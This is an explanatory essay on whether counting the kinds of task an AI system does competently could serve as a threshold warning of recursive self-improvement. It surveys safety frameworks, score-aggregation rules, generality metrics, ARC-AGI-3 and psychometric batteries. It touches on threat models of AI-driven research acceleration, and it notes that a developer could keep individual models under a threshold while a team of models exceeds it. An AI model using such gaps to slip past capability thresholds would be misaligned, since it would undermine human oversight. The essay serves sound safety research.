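# Measuring the breadth of AI capability as a test for self-improvement thresholds

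## Self-improvement thresholds and the case for measuring breadth

The breadth of an AI system's capability is the number of different kinds of task it can do competently, regardless of how well it does its best ones. A system that writes excellent software but does little else is narrower than one that writes worse software but can also read contracts, plan laboratory work and follow a philosophical argument. Under one AI policy proposal, competence at enough kinds of task is a warning sign that a system may be close to driving its own further improvement, and its developer should take stronger precautions before that happens.

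Many AI researchers take that prospect seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees worried most often that power would concentrate in few hands and that progress would speed up out of public sight. They disagreed about when this might happen, and university researchers were more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

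### Benchmarks, safety frameworks and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems on the same work. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model gets a real open-source codebase and bug report, and must change the code so that it fixes the fault and passes the project's own tests. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper, and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Models have now saturated both benchmarks, meaning they score so close to 100% that the results no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that SWE-bench scores went from low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, models reproduced about 20% of results in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months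 later.

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if a test finds one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or rates of progress that are meant to trigger stronger precautions.

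OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a threshold in operation. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that the company's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as the framework defines them, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra to research environments with higher security. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power its researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Growth in work on other models offset about 85% of that fall, so the restriction mostly shifted training to other models and hardly reduced the total.

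In that case, OpenAI acted on signs of what the model might be able to do, before anyone had established that it could. A threshold for self-improvement would have to work the same way, since the improvement could be well under way by the time there was proof. There is no settled practice to copy. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the conditions in existing schemes have mostly been technical qualities of a model, such as its result on a dangerous-capability test or evidence that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed a value that would trigger limits.

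### Three things called self-improvement

"Self-improvement" has many meanings. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that the field uses the same vocabulary for a model that corrects its own draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase. Three meanings matter for setting thresholds.

The most literal form of self-improvement is a program that rewrites its own code. The strictest version, in theory, is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an agent that may change any part of its code if it first formally proves that the change is beneficial. Recent working systems test changes instead of requiring proof. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes several, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each modification and keeps an archive of varied versions of itself so that it can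 develop a promising change along more than one line. Such agents usually rewrite the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent, and can leave the model itself unchanged.

A second meaning is AI systems doing AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks this work into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose which to pursue, then design experiments, which includes writing code and assembling data. They run large experiments across many machines, watch for failures, and analyze the results, which inform the next round of ideas. An AI system can take over some or all of these stages without changing its own code. It may work on its successor or on an unrelated model.

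Anthropic's essay describes a case from April 2026 in which the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents did AI research, but the project did not require them to become better at it.

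That further step is the third meaning, a feedback loop in which gains produce further gains. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the loop as AI helping with its own research and development, which yields better AI, which helps more. "Self" there refers to the process, which feeds back into itself whether or not any single system does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, and that growing AI participation alone does not show that such a loop exists.

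Suppose AI assistance doubles a laboratory's research output, but the next improvement takes three times as much work as the last one of the same size. The next improvement will then take 50% longer than the last, even though the AI is doing a great deal of research. Self-improvement can sustain itself only if research output grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

"Recursive self-improvement" fits this last meaning best, where each gain makes the next one easier, but usage varies even within one company. In its essay, Anthropic uses the phrase only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that "we are not there yet." In another 2026 essay, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei applies the phrase to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and writes that this is starting to happen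 across the industry. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei is describing a process that has begun and the company is describing an end point that it has not reached.

AI already plays a large part in AI research, though people still steer the work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a way to track how much of the company's research and development AI performs. By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of that work, meaning it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the share was under 1% in February, that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously,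 and that Claude models did the grading. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but high-level planning was a minimal part of their output. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

### The argument for a breadth threshold

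Measuring breadth makes sense even though the worry is about one activity, AI research, because that activity draws on many different abilities. OpenAI describes its research as a chain of steps in which a failure at any point can hold up the whole, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and seldom test generating and ranking research ideas. A developer who watched only coding scores could therefore see a model reach the top of the scale while people still did the work that set the pace of research, and would have no warning before people were no longer needed for that work. A measure covering many kinds of ability might supply that warning.

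One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed remarked that the more concrete a red line is, the further it gets from the abstract risk behind it. Any threshold in this area faces this difficulty. A breadth score is an attempt to address it with a number that outsiders can check and that measures a property general enough to bear on the risk.

Set out as an argument, the proposal has three premises:

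1. Breadth can be validly measured.
2. Breadth predicts the capacity for open-ended self-improvement.
3. Systems would cross a line on the measure early enough for people to act.

If all three hold, a company or a legislature has good reason to tie precautions to a breadth score.

The first premise, about measurement, requires that breadth be a real property of AI systems and that the scores track it. Psychologists call this construct validity. Tests labelled as covering ten domains could all reward the same skill, such as keeping track of long instructions. A system good at that skill would then look broad even if it wasn't.

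The second premise concerns predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts performance elsewhere. The premise is about open-ended self-improvement, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from bounded self-refinement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external standard, such as a set of software tests. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standards or the machinery by which it improves. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded. Evidence that broad systems do well at bounded self-refinement would only partly support the premise.

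The premise also has a weaker and a stronger version, and someone can accept the weaker without the stronger. On the weaker version, self-improvement requires breadth. A low score would then show that a system cannot yet improve itself, but a high score would not show that it can, so the measure would serve only to rule the capacity out. On the stronger version, breadth is enough to produce the capacity, so a high score would itself be cause for alarm.

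The third premise is about time, and it can be false even when the other two are true. After a system's score crosses the line, there must be enough time to run the tests, agree on what they mean and put precautions in place before the system becomes able to drive its own improvement. A developer can get more warning by setting the line lower, but precautions then take effect long before there is anything to guard against. The amount of warning a given line provides also depends on how fast scores are rising. If progress doubles in speed, the same line gives half as much warning.

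### Other things a threshold could measure

There are three main alternatives to breadth as the basis for a threshold. One is skill at AI research tasks, which an evaluator measures by giving a system pieces of that work and scoring the results. Field and colleagues name PaperBench, RE-Bench and MLE-bench as benchmarks of this sort. Anthropic also tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and having it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Evaluators can also study uplift, the factor by which AI help raises the output of human researchers, and Chan and colleagues propose randomised trials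 that compare people and AI systems on research tasks.

Others would measure the pace of progress instead of abilities. If AI systems are speeding up the making of AI, new models should improve faster than they used to. The usual measure is acceleration, the current pace divided by the pace in an earlier period. The research group Epoch AI maintains a capability index, which gives each model a single number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before, with the change occurring in April 2024. That date roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the speed-up could have come from a new method. An evaluator who tests pace must therefore also work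 out how much of the change AI itself caused. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's framework combines the two steps and tests for a doubling of the earlier pace that AI automation could plausibly account for.

The remaining candidate is the strength of the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes comparing how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity with how much harder the remaining research becomes. Each round of gains fades while difficulty grows faster, but the gains amplify themselves once productivity grows faster. According to the paper, the threshold is the boundary between these two conditions and does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. The test applies to the whole research operation, including its people, computers and methods, so the same model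 could fall on different sides of the boundary in two different laboratories.

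## What breadth of capability means

People who call an AI system "general" may mean that it has breadth or a related property. One such property is level, which is how well a system does any one kind of task. Another is evenness, which is how similar its levels are from one kind to the next. A third is generality in its technical sense, which is success on all tasks up to some degree of difficulty, whatever their subject. A fourth is learning efficiency, which is how little practice a system needs to pick up a new skill.

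A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A chess program plays chess at a very high level but has almost no breadth. A system that does everything equally badly is perfectly even, but it has no breadth because it does nothing competently. A system whose developer spent heavily on training it for each kind of task can be broad and still be slow to learn a new one.

To count kinds of task, a tester has to choose which kinds to list and what counts as competence in each. If the tester splits programming into web development, databases and graphics, a good programmer gets three entries instead of one. The lists also tend to come from human life. A ten-domain score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, takes its domains from a theory of human intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) asks whether human "general intelligence"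 is universal or a broad but fairly specialised ability. If it is specialised, a list of human skills can measure breadth only across the things people do. That is probably good enough for a self-improvement threshold, since AI research is human work that AI systems are taking over.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to separate level of performance from breadth. It sorts AI systems into a grid, with rows for performance and two columns for breadth, narrow and general. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. The next two rows start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top row is for systems that outperform every human. The paper places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in the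 top row of the narrow column and ChatGPT in the "emerging" row of the general column. The grid therefore shows that a system can perform at a very high level and still be narrow. But with only two columns, it cannot record gradual growth in breadth, which a threshold would need to track.

### Combining scores from several domains

Suppose a tester scores three systems in five domains. A score of 100 matches a skilled human professional, higher scores are possible, and the pass mark is 60.

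| | Specialist | All-rounder | System with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 250 | 55 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Contract review | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Negotiation | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Laboratory planning | 30 | 55 | 10 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 74 | 55 | 66 |
| **Geometric mean** | 45.8 | 55 | 52.8 |
| **Minimum** | 30 | 55 | 10 |
| **Domains passed** | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The four rules produce four different rankings. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by five, so a very high score in one domain makes up for low scores in the others, and the specialist comes first. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. Doubling any one score raises the result by 15%, whether the score goes from 10 to 20 or from 250 to 500. The specialist's programming score therefore counts for much less, and the all-rounder comes first. The all-rounder also has the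 highest minimum score, but it passes no domains. The system with a gap passes by far the most domains, so it comes first on that count.

Small choices within a rule affect how the same systems rank as much as the choice of rule does. If the tester caps every score at 100, the specialist drops from first place to last because its arithmetic mean falls from 74 to 44. If the tester lowers the pass mark from 60 to 50, the all-rounder passes all five domains and rises from last place to first.

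The number of domains a system passes fits the definition of breadth best. Evenness is a poor substitute because it ranks the all-rounder first, even though that system passes no domains. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far scores lie from their average, is 0 for the all-rounder, 28 for the system with a gap and 88 for the specialist.

The most useful rule depends on how abilities combine in the work the threshold covers. If AI research is a chain in which any weak step holds up the whole, as OpenAI describes it, then the minimum is the best guide to whether a system could do the research alone. But a laboratory whose staff supplied the one missing skill could still get a lot of research out of the system, and the minimum would not show this.

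### Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

All of these rules assume that a score of 80 in contract review means the same as an 80 in programming. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) argue in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that this is almost never true, and they show how misleading comparisons across tasks can be when the tasks differ in difficulty.

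In one example, two agents each take six tasks of four questions, and both average 0.625. The first agent scores above zero on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. The first looks more general because its scores vary much less (a variance of 0.016 against 0.203). But when the questions are ordered by difficulty, the second looks more general. It answers the easy questions reliably and fails on the hard ones, while the first is inconsistent at every level of difficulty and gets every question of one type wrong, including the easy ones.

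Their own measure starts from a curve, ψ(h), which gives the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then take the same area with each part weighted by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Spread and generality follow from these two numbers:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), and Γ = 1/S

Three hypothetical systems attempt tasks spread evenly along a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. Each system solves half of the tasks, so each has a capability of 5.

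- One solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. M is 12.5, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite.
- Another solves half the tasks at every difficulty. M is 25, the spread is 5 and the generality is 0.2.
- The last solves only the harder half. M is 37.5, the spread is about 7.1 and the generality is about 0.14.

A perfectly general system is predictable because if it can solve a task, it can also solve every easier one. A system that can do every trivial task but nothing harder has infinite generality, even though it has no breadth by a professional standard of competence.

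The measure also identifies real specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to 48 people and 12 computer programs that completed series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had very high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed simple series of other kinds. In a maze test with 496 participants, capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03).

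The measure's weak point is its difficulty scale. When the same researchers analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 under one way of ranking the 150 flowers by difficulty and 0.11 under another. To apply the measure to AI research, a tester would have to put a mathematical proof, a software fault and a negotiation on one scale, and there is no agreed way to do that.

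In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that testers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They say intelligence tests rest on two doubtful assumptions: that some fixed set of tasks can represent ability as a whole, and that a single hidden capacity explains success on those tasks. They show that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, do not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is fairly weak evidence, since votes reflect taste as well as ability, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. A tester can count the tasks a system does well without knowing why, so a breadth threshold can work whether or not AI models have a single general ability.

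The paper is less successful at saying what to measure. It first defines generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, which leaves open who chooses the distribution. It then points out that two systems with the same average can fail on very different tasks, and redefines generality as the reciprocal of spread, citing Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. However, its formula for spread differs from theirs and measures how far a system's successes lie from their own average difficulty. By that formula, a system that solves only the easier half of the tasks and one that solves only the harder half have the same spread, about 3.2. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a spread of about 9.1, so it counts as less general than one that solves everything only up to difficulty 5. The 2021 formula from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gives neither of these odd results.

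Dhar and colleagues point out that an estimate of average performance can be wrong because there are too few questions per task or too few tasks, and that adding questions to the same tasks does not make up for having too few tasks. For example, a thousand extra programming questions would not show how well a system reviews contracts.

### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

The discussion so far concerns what a system can already do, but Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. If one system needs ten rounds to learn to play a game well and another needs ten million, both reach the same level, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.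 These quantities are hard to measure. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) builds on the definition to propose a single computable number, the g-index.

The best-known attempt to test learning directly is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. The latest version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games that the player has never seen. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experiment. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much a model can gain from what it has read.

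The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level of a game, the foundation divides a human baseline by the number of actions the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Efficiency above the baseline counts only up to 1.15 times, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the average. Later levels carry more weight than early ones. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if as few as two of the ten members of the public who tried it could finish.

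At launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The scores of OpenAI's models over the following months show how quickly that changed:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Setup with OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | March | 0.20% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

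The July score started a dispute about the setup. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company let the model keep its reasoning and condense older material instead of losing it. The foundation replied that it uses a common setup, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair.

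ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, called a provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one action to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the adapter affected the score more than the model's reasoning setting did. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and at the highest one it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

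Other companies' results also depend on the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. If a law had set a threshold of 90%, a few software settings would have determined whether Gemini 4 Argon crossed it. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the adapter score is more informative for a safety threshold, because a developer that wants to automate its research will use whatever setup works best.

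Some setups are also tailored to the test. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 without a harness scored 0.0% on a version of one game. It scored 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built using a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. A high score can therefore reflect the skill of the people who built the harness, and it may not carry over to other unfamiliar tasks.

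Unlike a fixed list of familiar tasks, a test like this can show whether a system copes with tasks its developer did not prepare it for. That matters for AI research, where much of the work is new. But ARC-AGI-3 captures only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the actions a model takes in a new game but ignores its earlier training, so a model that had practised on millions of similar games could look like a fast learner. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but does not rule it out.

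The test is also narrow. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A model can also be good at the games but bad at similar tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, and working out an unstated goal is one of the four abilities tested. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the model very poor at working out what a user wants it to do, and says that most feedback on it has been negative. This is one commentator's judgment, but it is a good reason to test learning efficiency alongside breadth, not instead of it.

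### A specialist, an all-rounder and a team

The specialist in the table, a superhuman programmer that is weak at everything else, is narrow by most of these definitions. It passes one domain out of five, its scores are very uneven, and if it fails easy tasks outside programming, its generality is low. Only an uncapped arithmetic mean makes it look broad. It is still an awkward case for a breadth threshold, because programming is a large part of AI research. A laboratory could use this system to speed up its work a great deal, even though the system still passed only one domain. Whether that could lead to self-improvement without people supplying the other skills is a question about the second premise, and no definition of breadth can settle it.

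The all-rounder scores 55 everywhere and passes nothing. If its next version scores six points higher across the board, it passes everything, and its breadth goes from zero to five in a single release. A regulator who saw only the count would have had no warning. The regulator could see progress earlier by asking for the scores themselves or by using several pass marks.

A team of specialist models can have more breadth than any of its members. Suppose a developer has five models, each of which scores 100 in its own domain and 30 in the other four, and adds a coordinator that sends each task to one of them. Each model alone has a breadth of one, but the team has a breadth of five if the coordinator always picks the right model. Even if it picks the right model only 80% of the time, the team averages 86 in every domain and still passes them all.

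It makes sense to credit the team with that breadth, since the team does the work. Real systems already get their results this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competition that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an open-source model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game with short runs of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later. Frieder credits the result to many choices about design, training and operation rather than to any one component.

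Testing each domain separately can still overrate a team of models. Much of AI research needs several skills at once. For example, someone designing an experiment has to know what the code can do and what the results would mean. Five specialists might pass every test and still fail at a project that spans their domains, because information gets lost each time one hands work to another. A tester would need to include some tasks that combine domains and run them on the whole team, with the tools and memory it has in actual use. If a threshold applied only to individual models, a developer could keep each one below it while running a team well above it.

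## Batteries adapted from human intelligence tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them, and some AI researchers now use their work. A psychometric battery is a set of tests given together to measure several mental abilities, as in an IQ test. Researchers can adapt a battery for AI to compare a model's range of abilities with a person's.

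### How psychologists build a battery

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main steps in building a human intelligence test. Psychologists start with a theory of which abilities exist, because nobody can observe an ability directly. For each ability they write items, which are single questions or tasks that people with more of the ability should do better on. They then give the items to a sample of the people the test is meant for and run a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items on which the same people tend to do well. If a memory item groups with the vocabulary items, they rewrite or drop it and try again. They usually choose items using one part of the sample and check the choice on another, so that chance patterns do not decide what goes into the test.

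The designers also decide how much each test counts toward the total, and they set norms, which describe how a large sample of people scored. A raw score of 31 out of 40 means little on its own, but norms might show that 84% of adults score lower.

A good battery must be reliable as well as valid. A reliable test gives consistent results, but *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee validity. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high, for example, is reliable but inaccurate. For AI models, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends checking whether results stay the same across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different tool settings.

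### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). The theory arranges mental abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing, combined John Carroll's three-layer model with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version, which include fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned), smell, touch and bodily movement.

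These layers come from factor analysis of people's test scores. Psychologists treat short-term memory and visual processing as separate abilities because some people are much better at one than the other. The theory therefore describes how people differ, and AI models may differ in other ways.

### The AGI Score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the theory for AI. The paper has 33 authors, including McGrew. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the proficiency of its thinking. Their AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, and a system that reaches 100% is AGI. They left out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and they separated storing new memories from retrieving old ones. That gave them ten domains, each worth 10%:

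| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds | 0% | 7% |
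| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly and without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
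| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of smaller abilities, most of them worth 1% or 2%. In each of the five areas of mathematics, a model earns 1% for basic ability and another 1% for proficiency. A model gets full marks in arithmetic if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, without having memorised the answers. For science, a model needs the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology, and earns nothing extra for the third.

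A few parts of the scoring use human norms. To test induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker has to work out the missing pattern in a grid. A model gets nothing for scoring below the human median, 1% for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2% for scoring at the 90th percentile or above. It takes the test once in words and once in pictures, so it can get up to 4%.

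Fixed pass marks like these can make the total jump. A model gets four points toward its AGI Score for avoiding hallucinations if it makes up fewer than 5% of its answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A new version that cuts this rate from 5.1% to 4.9% gains all four points, though users would hardly notice a difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing one dataset, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date. They accept that different graders may give the same model different scores, but a regulator would find it hard to enforce a threshold on a score that depends on who did the grading.

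### The zero for long-term memory

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on long-term memory storage. In these tests, a model receives new information, such as the hobbies of several invented people, a 3,000-word story or a phone number. The model then has to recall it in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In some tests the gap is a week. The model cannot use external tools such as internet search.

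Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models' condition to amnesia. They call ways of working around such a weakness "capability contortions". One example is loading a whole codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. They argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Workarounds can still help a lot, however. Frieder's ARC Prize agents did well by keeping notes in files. For a self-improvement threshold, it matters little whether a research agent remembers yesterday's experiment or reads its own notes about it. A score of zero correctly identifies a weakness in the model, but it probably understates what a laboratory could do with that model and a good note-keeping system.

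On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the leading models of 2026 have no official score. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, but newer models may do much better. Hendrycks and colleagues relate adaptation to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on that test in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher a few months later. Adaptation is worth only 1% of the AGI Score, so even a gain this large would barely change the total.

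In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja has since become more confident in those figures because of newer models.

### Three clinical tests in more depth

The AGI Score covers many abilities with a few tasks each. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) introduces NeuroCognition, which uses three well-known tests and studies each more closely. One is Raven's matrices, which models took both as pictures and as text, with strings of characters in place of shapes.

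Another is a test of spatial working memory. The player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. Good players avoid boxes they have already ruled out. The score is

S = (tokens found ÷ tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

A player who finds six of eight tokens and makes ten avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

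The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well someone adapts when a rule changes. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match is right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the player needed, so ten guesses score 0.5. Rules the player never completes score zero.

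Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On all three tests, the models did better with text than with pictures. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices. They averaged 81% on the picture version in an earlier study, while nine people who took the text version scored 43% to 44%. GPT-5 scored 54% on the text version with multiple-choice answers and 60.5% when it wrote its own answers.

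On the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 with a text description added, although the text gave no new information. The models have since improved, so the gap may be smaller now.

Some results were also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, but the standard deviation over three identical runs was 0.38, so a single run could have given a very different score.

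To check validity, Haznitrama and colleagues compared their tests with existing benchmarks of similar abilities. Scores on the picture matrices correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87), but only six models had both scores. Card sorting scores correlated weakly with scores on a task-switching benchmark (0.24, with ten models). These samples are too small to establish whether the tests measure the intended abilities. The paper also reports a factor analysis of 156 models, in which one factor explained most of the variation across ten standard benchmarks.

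### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science instead of adapting a single theory of intelligence. Its framework also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

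Burnell and colleagues want to give AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms, and the results would not be weighted or combined into a total. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does in the others.

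Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools for the memory tests, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Still, as with ARC-AGI-3, testing the whole system is the better choice for a safety threshold.

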